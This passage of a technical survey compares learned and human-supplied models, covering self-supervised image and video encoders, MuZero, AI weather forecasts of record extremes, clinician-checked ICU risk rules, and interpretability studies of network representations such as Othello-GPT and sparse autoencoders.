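The choice of goal and data affects which tasks an encoder does well on. Assran and colleagues froze several encoders and trained the same kind of small classifier on each. On Something-Something v2, a test of recognising hand movements in video, V-JEPA 2 reached 75.3%, against 50.7% for DINOv2, an image encoder of similar size. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, DINOv2 led by 86.1% to 84.6%. These differences may come from the training data as well as the goal, because the encoders learned from different data, and V-JEPA 2's included videos from Something-Something v2, without their labels.

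### Collapse

As with Lee and colleagues' patient model, an encoder can meet the joint-embedding goal perfectly but uselessly by giving every input the same numbers. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, call this complete collapse. In dimensional collapse, the representations still differ, but only along a few dimensions. For example, if 128 numbers always rise and fall together, they carry no more information than one.

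Other training goals penalize collapse. A network can't rebuild an image from numbers that are the same for every image, and it can't predict labels correctly without keeping the categories apart. With InfoNCE, a collapsed network gives every candidate view the same probability of being the match, so with four candidates its loss stays at log 4, or about 1.39.

V-JEPA 2 uses two safeguards. The weights of the copy E′ are a moving average of the encoder's past weights, so the target changes slowly. The stop-gradient sg prevents training from changing the target directly to make it easier to predict. These safeguards work in practice, but Balestriero and LeCun object that the usual safeguards are poorly understood and sensitive to their settings, and that some permit a low loss even when the representations have degenerated. They also object that fixing one problem with such safeguards tends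 to be followed by another.

Their alternative, LeJEPA, adds an explicit requirement that the representations of many inputs form an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud that is equally wide in every direction. The shape of a cloud is hard to check in hundreds of dimensions, so the added term, SIGReg, projects the cloud onto random lines and tests whether the points on each line follow a bell curve. A collapsed encoder fails this test because all its points land on one spot. Balestriero and LeCun argue for this shape because nobody knows in advance what people will use the representation for. They prove that if the cloud is wider in some directions than in others, a standard linear predictor trained on it will have a larger systematic error on at least one possible task than it would with an even cloud.

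A LeJEPA encoder trained on ImageNet's images without labels reached 79% accuracy with a linear classifier on top. Das and Chaudhari (2026) dispute the explanation in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*. They report that SIGReg does not achieve its target, an isotropic Gaussian, in practice. They also report that the target conflicts with the other half of the loss, which makes a representation's length depend on its direction, because the two are independent in an isotropic Gaussian. Their own term constrains length and direction separately, and it matched LeJEPA's ImageNet accuracy in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. LeJEPA evidently avoids collapse, but its success can't be evidence that an isotropic Gaussian is the ideal shape, because its representations do not have that shape.

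### A decline that the main score did not show

Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, found a subtler failure at a much larger scale. Their image encoder has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained mainly on a set of 1.689 billion images. A student network learns to match a slowly changing teacher on whole images and on hidden patches, and another term in the training objective spreads the representations out. After about 200,000 steps, the encoder became worse at segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which object), as the representations of individual patches became too similar to those of unrelated patches. ImageNet classification accuracy did not reveal this problem because it rose throughout training.

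Their remedy, Gram anchoring, uses an earlier version of the network as a reference:

L = ‖X·Xᵀ − G·Gᵀ‖².

Each row of X is the present network's representation of one patch, scaled to length 1, and G contains the same for the earlier network. The products contain the similarity of every patch to every other patch in the image. The representations can change as long as these similarities stay close to the earlier ones. When the earlier network was given higher-resolution images, the score on ADE20k, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, rose from 50.3 to 55.7, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 88.2% to 88.0%.

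The finished encoder scored 55.9 on ADE20k, against 42.7 for SigLIP 2, which learned from images paired with text. On ImageNet, SigLIP 2 scored slightly higher, at 89.1% to 88.4%. The encoder learned without human labels, but these scores still depend on them, because people must label examples to train the final linear layer.

Others have since adopted and revised the method. *HERO* (2026) applies it to microscope images of tissue for cancer research, using a reference network from before the patch representations began to deteriorate. *CODI* (2026) reports a segmentation score 1.2 points higher than Gram anchoring when both methods refine the same small DINOv2 model, and 2.9 points higher when CODI trains from scratch. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) finds that the effect of anchoring depends on the network's size and the reference. A reference from the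 older DINO model mainly helped a medium-sized network match the same spot across different views, but mainly helped a larger network recover the appearance of a patch. A single segmentation score would not distinguish these two effects.

### Planning inside a learned model

An encoder describes what is there, and a world model, such as the patient simulators described earlier, adds the effects of actions. Many such models predict a reward along with the next state:

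(next z, r) = f(z, a),

where z is the representation of the present state, a is an action and r is a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome is. Training reduces the difference between the predicted and the actual next state, and between the predicted and the actual reward. To plan, the system runs many possible sequences of actions through f without carrying them out, adds up the predicted rewards, and performs the first action of the best sequence. It then observes the result and plans again.

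Assran and colleagues built a version for a robot arm, V-JEPA 2-AC, that needs no reward. They froze the video encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot video, including failed attempts. An action is seven numbers that describe the change in the gripper's position, its angle and how far it is open. Instead of a reward, the system uses a photograph of the goal, and it looks for the actions that minimise

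‖P(actions; s, z) − z_goal‖₁,

the distance between the predicted representation and that of the photograph, with s as the gripper's present state. It samples 800 candidates at random, keeps the best, samples again around those, and repeats this for ten rounds. Each action takes 16 seconds to plan.

The researchers tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. It moved a cup to a new place in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10%. In one of the laboratories, the researchers also tested Cosmos, which plans by generating video. It never completed the task with either object and took four minutes per action. The samples are small, and the tasks are not equally hard. V-JEPA 2-AC grasped the box in only 25% of the trials that tested grasping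 alone, but in the trials for moving objects it was given extra photographs of the intermediate steps.

The model's predictions can be rough. In one published example, the arm needed to move 10 cm, and the model's best-scoring action was a move of about 5 cm in the right direction. Planning again after every move makes up for such errors, but they accumulate over longer plans. The model also can't reliably infer which direction an action refers to when the robot's base is out of the picture, yet it still produces a prediction, with no measure of uncertainty. The researchers found this problem themselves and tried different camera positions by hand until one worked. They also saw that movements larger than about 13 cm were rare in the training data, so they limited each movement to that distance.

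### What people still supply

People also choose the form of the network. In a convolutional network, they apply one small filter across the whole image, assuming that an edge looks much the same wherever it appears. For a black-and-white image, a 3 × 3 filter has nine weights. A unit connected to every pixel of a 256 × 256 image would need 65,536 weights and would have to learn about edges separately in each location.

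Attention, the main operation in the networks behind DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2, makes fewer assumptions about which parts of the input should affect each other. For each position i, the network computes a query q, and for each position j, a key k and a value v. It then combines the values using weights proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d), where d is the length of a key. Training therefore determines which patches affect which others. But the formula doesn't include a patch's position, so both systems add a code for it. The robot model also blocks attention to later frames so that it can't use them to make its predictions.

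Data selection matters at least as much. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and used shorter training runs to compare the raw collection with their selection from it. Accuracy on a test of plant and animal species was 70.1% with the raw images and 87.0% with the selected ones. The difference on ImageNet was much smaller, 84.8% against 87.2%. An older encoder, DINOv2, grouped the images so that the program could sample them evenly, so a distinction missing from DINOv2 could affect which images its successor learned from. The team also added existing research collections, and one training batch in ten, on average, came from ImageNet alone. For V-JEPA 2, a program selected YouTube videos that resembled the training sets of four established video collections, which raised average accuracy by 1.4 points. Enlarging the network from 300 million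 to 1 billion parameters raised it by about as much.

The training goal is the hardest of these choices to check because it affects what the network leaves out. A goal that favours predictable content suits a robot that has to follow a moving cup. But on a chest X-ray, the important detail may be a small shadow that can't be predicted from the surrounding tissue, and a network trained to predict hidden patches from their surroundings may leave it out.

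## When does a learned model do better than a supplied one, and when does it not?

Board games and weather forecasting offer some of the clearest comparisons between learned and supplied models, because people agree on who won a game and almost always agree on what the temperature was. Games suit learning unusually well because the rules never change, a program can play as many games as its owners can pay for, and losing a game harms nobody.

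### Go with less and less human knowledge

DeepMind built a series of Go programs that each started with less human knowledge than the one before. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict moves from records of human games. It also used hand-made features, such as the number of empty points around a group of stones. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, used no human games and almost none of those features. It started from the rules and learned by playing against itself. DeepMind reported that it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

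These programs still used the rules to plan. AlphaZero looks ahead by trying a move, working out the new position from the rules, and repeating this for many lines of play. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules in this search with a learned model. Their program, MuZero, has three parts that train together:

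- s = h(recent positions) turns the board into a set of numbers;
- (r, next s) = g(s, a) predicts the reward r and the next set of numbers after a move a;
- (p, v) = f(s) gives a probability for each move and an estimate v of the final result.

Training runs the model forward five moves and corrects its errors in the reward, the estimated result and the move probabilities, which should match those that a full search produces. The numbers in s don't have to describe the board.

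MuZero, which learned its own model, matched AlphaZero, which was given the rules, at chess and shogi and slightly outperformed it at Go. MuZero trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, yet its learned model of Go worked as well as the true rules even when both programs searched for ten seconds. The benefit of learning the model was that the same method could also learn 57 Atari video games. Its median score on them was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier program, which did not plan ahead. Planning helped less in these games than in Go. Scores levelled off at about 100 simulations per search, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate for Atari.

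MuZero still needed another program that followed the rules to carry out every move of every training game and determine the winner. Training on each board game used a million batches of 2,048 examples. Medicine has no equivalent program, because none can determine what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment.

### Weather on an ordinary day

Weather forecasters already have a supplied model that works well. HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), solves equations that describe how the atmosphere changes. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi are neural networks that contain no such equations. They learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its present state, and they repeat this step to forecast days ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues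 (2025) report in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* that these networks are 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast as the leading physics-based models. ECMWF has run its own learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based system since 2025.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares these three networks with HRES over land in 2020. All three forecast wind speed more accurately than HRES at nearly all lead times (how far in advance the forecast is made). GraphCast and Fuxi also forecast temperature more accurately at most lead times.

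Much of the supplied knowledge reaches the networks through their data. They learned from ERA5, which comes from a physics-based model that its makers adjusted to fit observations, and they start each forecast from a physics-based estimate of the present weather.

### Record heat

In a study first released in 2025, Zhang and colleagues then looked only at record-breaking weather. They counted a heat record whenever the temperature in one small grid cell exceeded every ERA5 value for that cell and calendar month between 1979 and 2017, which happened 162,751 times in 2020. HRES was more accurate than the networks on heat, cold and wind records at almost all lead times. The networks' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the old maximum. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks interpolate between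 past weather patterns, whereas physical laws still hold when the weather is new.

Part of the difference comes from what the networks are trained to output. Suppose the old record is 39°C, and tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 40°C. A network trained to minimise squared error should forecast the average, 38°C, and so never forecasts a new record. A physics-based run produces one possible outcome, so it forecasts a new record about half the time. If researchers score only the days when a record fell, they reward the model that forecasts more records and ignore its false alarms, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

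Zhang and colleagues knew of the problem and ran other tests that count false alarms, which HRES also won. But Zhang is also a co-author of a later study that is less favourable to HRES. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared forecasts for 2022 made one to ten days ahead, including those of another network, Aurora. Their miss rates and false-alarm ratios work out as follows for every 100 heat records that occurred:

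| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES came first when Biegert and colleagues scored only the days with records, but last at longer lead times under a score that counts a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. Correcting each model's tendency to forecast too many or too few records removed most of the difference, although Pangu-Weather remained the least informative. A city that can open cooling centres cheaply might prefer HRES, while one that has to close schools at every warning might prefer Aurora.

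A fairer comparison uses forecasts that state probabilities. An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same day, and the share of them that exceed a threshold gives a probability. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two learned ones: WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, and WeatherNext 2. One of their measures is

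CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be x or lower, y is the observed temperature, and the bracket is 1 if y ≤ x and 0 otherwise. A low score requires a narrow forecast in the right place. For temperatures three days ahead in 2022, WeatherNext 2 had a CRPS 25% lower than ECMWF's ensemble, and WeatherGen's was 17% lower.

The learned ensembles also did better on records. Wessel and colleagues scored forecasts of whether an event would happen with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. WeatherNext 2 improved on ECMWF's score for records by 24%, and WeatherGen by 21%. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. The physics-based ensemble was also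 badly calibrated for records, which happened 1.48 times as often as it forecast.

These results depend partly on which estimate of the temperature is treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's own operational analysis, which contains 795,818 record-breaking cases for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. With ERA5 as the truth, ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some lead times. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned ensembles again did better, but by less. WeatherNext 2 improved the score by 10% at three days and by 19% at three and a half. Even so, about half of the station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles. The study contradicts the general claim that physics-based models are better at record heat, but it covers only one year and one variable, so it doesn't show which models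 are better for storms or heavy rain.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A local heat record may resemble weather from another place in a network's training data. Sun and colleagues ran a stricter test on a network called FourCastNet. They removed from its training data every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which roughly removes all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. They then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms, whose pressure falls below 970 hPa.

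The network trained on all the data forecast the storms' intensification fairly well, though it made them somewhat too weak. When the network was trained without the strong cyclones, its pressure forecasts barely went below 980 hPa. If a storm was already stronger than any in the training data when the forecast began, this second network predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it forecast a moderate Category 3 storm and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Its average accuracy for global weather was about the same as the first network's, so the usual score would not have revealed the gap.

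The network could transfer some knowledge between regions. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the network forecast Category 5 storms in that region much better than the version trained without any strong cyclones. Storms outside the tropics did not help, even though many had equally low pressure, probably because different physical processes drive them. Transfer between regions may be why learned models can do well on local heat records, since the heat is new for the place but similar to heat elsewhere. However, Sun and colleagues tested only one network, which was older than the ensembles in the heat study.

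Newer models have improved more at locating storms than at predicting their strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared learned ensembles with ECMWF's on cyclones from 2025. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave a higher probability to the storm's actual position than ECMWF's ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored. But FGN and GenCast, another learned model, both forecast peak winds that were too weak, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed closer to the reference. ERA5, the data the two models were first trained on, understates cyclone winds. Their intensities stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on ECMWF's operational data, so they seem to have learned this error from ERA5 and kept it despite their designers' attempt to correct it.

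*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, a learned model, forecast typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall between 2020 and 2024, but did worse on rare, sudden turns such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

### Combining physics and learning

The simplest hybrid leaves the physics-based model as it is and learns to correct its output. Wessel and colleagues fitted a common correction of this kind for each grid cell, using forecasts from 2018 and 2019. If m is the average of ECMWF's ensemble and s² is its variance, the corrected forecast is a bell curve with

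mean = a + b·m + a seasonal term, and variance = γ + δ·s².

Correcting the forecasts with these few learned numbers per cell and lead time cut the share of records hotter than every forecast from 39–45% to 9–16%, about the same as for the learned ensembles. But the correction did this partly by widening the forecasts too much, so records happened only 0.72 times as often as it forecast. It improved the Brier score for records by 14%, compared with 24% for WeatherNext 2.

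NeuralGCM, which Google researchers published in 2024, combines the two more closely. It solves equations for the large-scale movement of air and uses neural networks for small-scale processes such as cloud formation. Its developers reported forecasts about as good as those of the best models of either kind, but warned that it does not extrapolate to substantially different climates. Wessel and colleagues could test it only on temperatures higher in the atmosphere, because it does not output temperatures near the ground.

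Researchers often propose building physical laws into the networks themselves. In a real cyclone, the pressure force towards the centre roughly balances the forces from the wind's rotation and the Earth's:

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f·V,

where g is gravity, Z is the height of a pressure surface, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed and f depends on latitude. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre. The fully trained version broke it too and still forecast strong storms fairly well, so enforcing the balance might not be enough to fill the gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes to the training data, in which case a supplied model would provide the examples that history lacks.

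### Fifteen clinicians and 126 rules

Doctors have no equations for patients as good as those for the atmosphere, but they can judge whether a pattern makes sense. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) had a program write rules and asked clinicians to assess them. The program used 24,508 intensive-care cases from 2001 to 2008, each with 17 variables such as age, heart rate and blood urea. It built decision trees to predict death in hospital, turned each path through a tree into an if-then rule, and used regression to select 126 useful rules.

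Fifteen clinicians, who did not see the death rates, then estimated on a five-point scale whether patients who fit each rule had a higher or lower risk than the whole group. Each clinician took 41 minutes on average to give the 126 answers, whereas writing a knowledge base in MYCIN's day could take several person-years. Gennatas and colleagues ranked the rules once by the clinicians' estimates and once by the actual death rates, and looked closely at the rules whose two ranks differed most.

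In some of the disagreements, the clinicians were wrong. They overestimated the danger of being over 80 when a patient's other measurements were good, and underestimated the danger of high urea or bilirubin in the blood. Other disagreements revealed faults in the data. One rule gave patients with very low coma scores, normally a sign of grave illness, a lower risk than the clinicians expected. In the database, patients on a breathing tube had the lowest possible score because staff could not test their responses. Of 6,493 patients with a tube, 19% died, compared with 28% of the 1,236 patients without a tube who scored below 8.

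There was a similar problem with the blood oxygen ratio, which indicates how well the lungs are working. It was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled those gaps with the average, 332.6. Nearly all of the patients with missing values had no breathing tube, while about 60% of those with measured values had one. Clinicians thought a ratio above the average meant low risk. Among patients whose ratio was above about 337, 4.6% of those without a tube died, as the clinicians would have expected, but 13% of those with a tube died. Most patients in that range had a tube, so the program had learned to treat a high ratio as a sign of one.

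The data did not record breathing tubes, just as the pneumonia data did not record how aggressively doctors treated a patient. The clinicians only had to judge a risk, without guessing which entry was missing, and their disagreement showed the researchers where to look. A comparison of which variables mattered most would have missed the problem, because the oxygen ratio came first both for a model trained on the data and for the clinicians. The method needs rules that people can read, and it will miss any false pattern that the clinicians also believe.

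### The bitter lesson

These cases bear on a long-running dispute about how much knowledge people should build into AI systems. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In the pattern he described, which Breunig (2025) quotes in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, researchers build in what they know, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then stalls until someone succeeds with large-scale search and learning.

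The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*. According to *The Wrong Classroom* (Bailey, 2019), Brooks argued that search and learning succeeded only because of human ingenuity in designing them, so Sutton's examples were never pure search and learning.

The Go programs support both men, because the two were counting different things. Each program used less knowledge of Go than the last and was no weaker as a result, as Sutton would predict. But people still designed MuZero's tree search and convolutional network.

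Weather forecasting fits Sutton's account less well. General-purpose networks came to outperform carefully written equations on ordinary days, but they learned from data that those equations had helped produce. Sutton's argument also relies on computing power becoming steadily cheaper. That makes it affordable to simulate more Category 5 storms, but it does not add real ones to the historical record.

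In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Sutton argue that systems trained on human data will be limited by what people already know, and should learn mainly by acting and observing the results. MuZero is a good example. A weather model, however, can't act on the atmosphere and has only one history to learn from. A hospital aid could learn from experience that asthma is dangerous, but only by sending asthmatics home and recording the deaths. A simulator would avoid the harm, but the aid would then learn only what the simulator had got from its makers or its data.

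### What the choice depends on

A learned model's accuracy depends most on how much data it has about the kind of case it must predict. Sun and colleagues also trained FourCastNet without a randomly chosen quarter of its data, while keeping all the strong cyclones, and it forecast Category 5 storms as well as it did with the full data. Removing a similar amount of data that included every strong cyclone ruined those forecasts. When data are scarce, supplied knowledge can partly make up for the shortage. When Gennatas and colleagues kept only the rules on which the clinicians and the records largely agreed, they reached their highest accuracy on later data with about half the training cases. Keeping only the 53 rules with the closest agreement made the model too simple, and its accuracy fell.

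A stable subject favours learning, because past cases remain a good guide. Dropping the disputed rules made the intensive-care model less accurate on held-back patients from the same years. But dropping the most disputed rules made it more accurate on patients from 2008 to 2012, and on the original patients after the database's managers had recoded their entries. A hospital that tested only on held-back patients would therefore have discarded the clinicians' contribution shortly before it became useful.

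Supplied knowledge helps with extrapolation only if it describes causes that still operate in the new case. The equations behind the HRES weather model describe such causes, so they can produce temperatures that nobody has recorded. People also supplied the CURB-65 pneumonia score, but its points only summarise which features were associated with death in past patients, and it underestimated the risk for people with cancer.

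The case for keeping both kinds of model is strong where errors have serious consequences. Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and learned forecasts in parallel. A large disagreement between them could prompt a closer look, as disagreement between the clinicians and the rules did. A second learned model would probably be a weaker check. The networks that Zhang and colleagues tested tended to go wrong on the same events, perhaps because they were all trained on ERA5.

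## What do learned representations contain, and do they match human concepts?

People could check a learned model against their own knowledge if they could tell what its representations contain. For each input, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called the layer's activations. Researchers can train a second program, called a probe, to read a known concept from those numbers. They can also change the numbers and see how the output changes, or split the numbers into simpler parts without deciding in advance what to look for.

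### A board that nobody described

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used probes and interventions to study a network trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. The network, Othello-GPT, is a small language model with a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc. It learned to predict the next move from 20 million random games. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The error rate was still only 0.02% when the training data left out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, so the network had not simply memorised games.

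Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square of the board from the activations. A linear probe computes

p = softmax(W·x),

where x is the list of activations, W is a table of weights that the probe learns, and softmax turns the results into probabilities for black, white and empty. The network itself stays frozen. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of the squares wrong, little better than the 26.7% for a network with random weights. A probe with a hidden layer of its own got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, while the same kind of probe still got about 25% wrong on the random network.

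The comparison with the random network is important because a large enough probe could calculate the board itself, even from activations that merely listed the moves so far. Even if the probe isn't doing this, its success shows only that the information is present, and the network may never use it.

To find out whether Othello-GPT used the board, Li and colleagues edited its activations until the probe read a board with one square changed. They repeated the step

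x ← x − α · ∂L/∂x,

where L is the probe's error measured against the altered board and α is a small step size. This is gradient descent with the weights fixed and the activations changing. The network then finished its calculation. Its predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by an average of 0.12 moves, against 2.68 without the edit. The edit worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. The network was therefore using its representation of the board to choose moves.

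The linear probes had failed because they tested for the wrong concept, the colour of each disc. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) shows that the network instead encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours", and that a linear probe can read this. As *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, the network predicts moves for both sides in turn, so a "mine" disc is black on Black's turn and white on White's. To work out a disc's colour, a probe would have to combine the "mine" or "yours" label with whose turn it is, which is an exclusive-or problem that no linear probe can solve. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a concept.

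### Finding features without naming them first

A sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts. It rests on the idea that a network stores features as directions, which are patterns across many activations, and that it can store more features than it has activations by letting the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. The autoencoder is a second network that learns a long dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and rebuilds each list of activations x from a few of them by minimising

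‖x − Σ fᵢ·dᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises using many directions at once. People then look at the inputs that activate a direction most strongly and name the direction, for example, "Golden Gate Bridge".

The learned dictionary can reveal features that nobody thought to probe for, but these features depend on the dictionary's size and on λ, and the dictionary doesn't show anything the reconstruction misses. People name the features by guessing what they represent. As with a probe, only an intervention can show whether the network uses a feature.

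*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper that mainly examines Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, looks for concepts that the model could put into words. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations affects the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. They used this average to rank the words that a given set of activations tends to make the model produce. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" appeared in the rankings for some layers and "seven" in those for later layers, though the model wrote neither word.

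They also asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and swapped one concept for another in its activations. The model then named rugby instead of soccer. In a further test, they split each concept's representation into a small part, made up of a few word directions and holding only 6–7% of the variance, and a large part containing the rest. Swapping the small part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the large part by the same amount.

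Most of what the model encodes about a concept therefore has little effect on what it can report. The model correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" appeared in the ranking only when the question was about when the events took place. Asking a model what it relied on could miss a great deal. The method can find only concepts that have a word, and in its basic form only those whose word is a single token.

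### Teaching a program's chess ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the activations of AlphaZero, a self-taught chess program, for concepts that might have no name. For each concept, they looked for the sparsest direction that met constraints taken from AlphaZero's games and searches. They kept a direction only if it helped to teach another program and contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

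Four grandmasters then tried chess puzzles built around these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Each saw 12 or 16 puzzles per stage. The published percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before they studied the solutions and 24 out of 52 afterwards. The largest individual gain was from 0 to 5 out of 12, and the smallest was one puzzle.

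In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further out, which provoked a pawn move, and then brought it back to that square. The pawn move weakened the enemy king, so a queen sacrifice worked a few moves later. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the analysis.

The evidence is encouraging but limited. The puzzles before and after were different and may not have been equally hard, and all four players saw the solutions, so there was no comparison group. Answers also counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's choice. This standard is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, but a hospital has no comparable authority to check a new concept found in an X-ray network.

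### Accurate predictions from the wrong structure

An earlier paper led by Keyon Vafa, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), tested networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each network received a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, and predicted the next turn. The most accurate one predicted legal turns 99% of the time, but the map implied by its routes looked little like Manhattan. Another, trained on shortest routes, completed 99% of its rides, but only about two-thirds when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with other legal turns.

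In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the most accurate network and found a good map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. They then edited the activations to represent the taxi as being next to its goal. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn led to the goal in at least one test.

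The network stores 4,516 intersections in superposition, with 90% of their variance in 244 dimensions. Rides in training began nine moves from the goal, but the typical distance in one of the tests was 32. After many moves, with the goal still far away, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, and an overlapping signal for another intersection can override it. The network then outputs a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the taxi's true position. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference greatly reduced these errors. A wrong output therefore doesn't always mean that knowledge is missing. More street data might not have helped this network much, because it already had the map but lost track of the taxi's position. This network had also performed best on detours, so the finding may not apply to the one trained on shortest routes.

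Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used a different test: what does a network assume when it learns a new task from a few examples? They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its answers. Newton's law is

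F ∝ m₁·m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems the best match was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't include distance at all, and each of the other four samples gave a different formula.

The test was demanding because a small planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, so the network had little chance to learn the masses. The comparison model that recovered Newton's law was given them. But if the network had found the law, its formulas should at least have made the force inversely proportional to the square of the distance, and none of the five did.

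Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello. They trained networks on small sets of made-up labels that depended only on the board, and checked whether the networks gave the same answer when different games led to the same board. A transformer (a network built on attention) that had already learned Othello was about as consistent as one that had not, scoring 0.703 against 0.708, but it was worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.624 against 0.843. The networks tended to group boards with the same legal moves, which is all that predicting a legal move requires. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board to find legal moves, because such a network may not draw on that representation when it learns something else. A hospital that adapts an accurate model to a new task with few cases can't assume that the model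 will carry over the right concepts.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows that two networks with identical outputs can be very different inside. Each network in the study takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so it draws a single picture, and each hidden unit can be viewed as a picture too. One network that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing ones they liked. The researchers trained another by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The Picbreeder network had fairly separate parts for separate features of the image. The trained network was fractured, meaning that information about one feature was split among disconnected pieces, and entangled, meaning that changing one feature also disturbed others. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may have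 the same fault, and that it would hurt performance most where training data are sparse. This is still a hypothesis, because their evidence comes from networks that each draw one small picture.

### Do different networks arrive at the same representation?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, what a network represents would depend less on its designers' choices.

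To compare two networks, researchers give both the same n items, such as photographs for one and their captions for the other. One measure, mutual nearest neighbours, finds the k items closest to each item in each network and calculates the average share that the two lists have in common. Another, linear CKA, compares the overall arrangement:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

Each row of X and Y is one network's representation of one item, with the average subtracted. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

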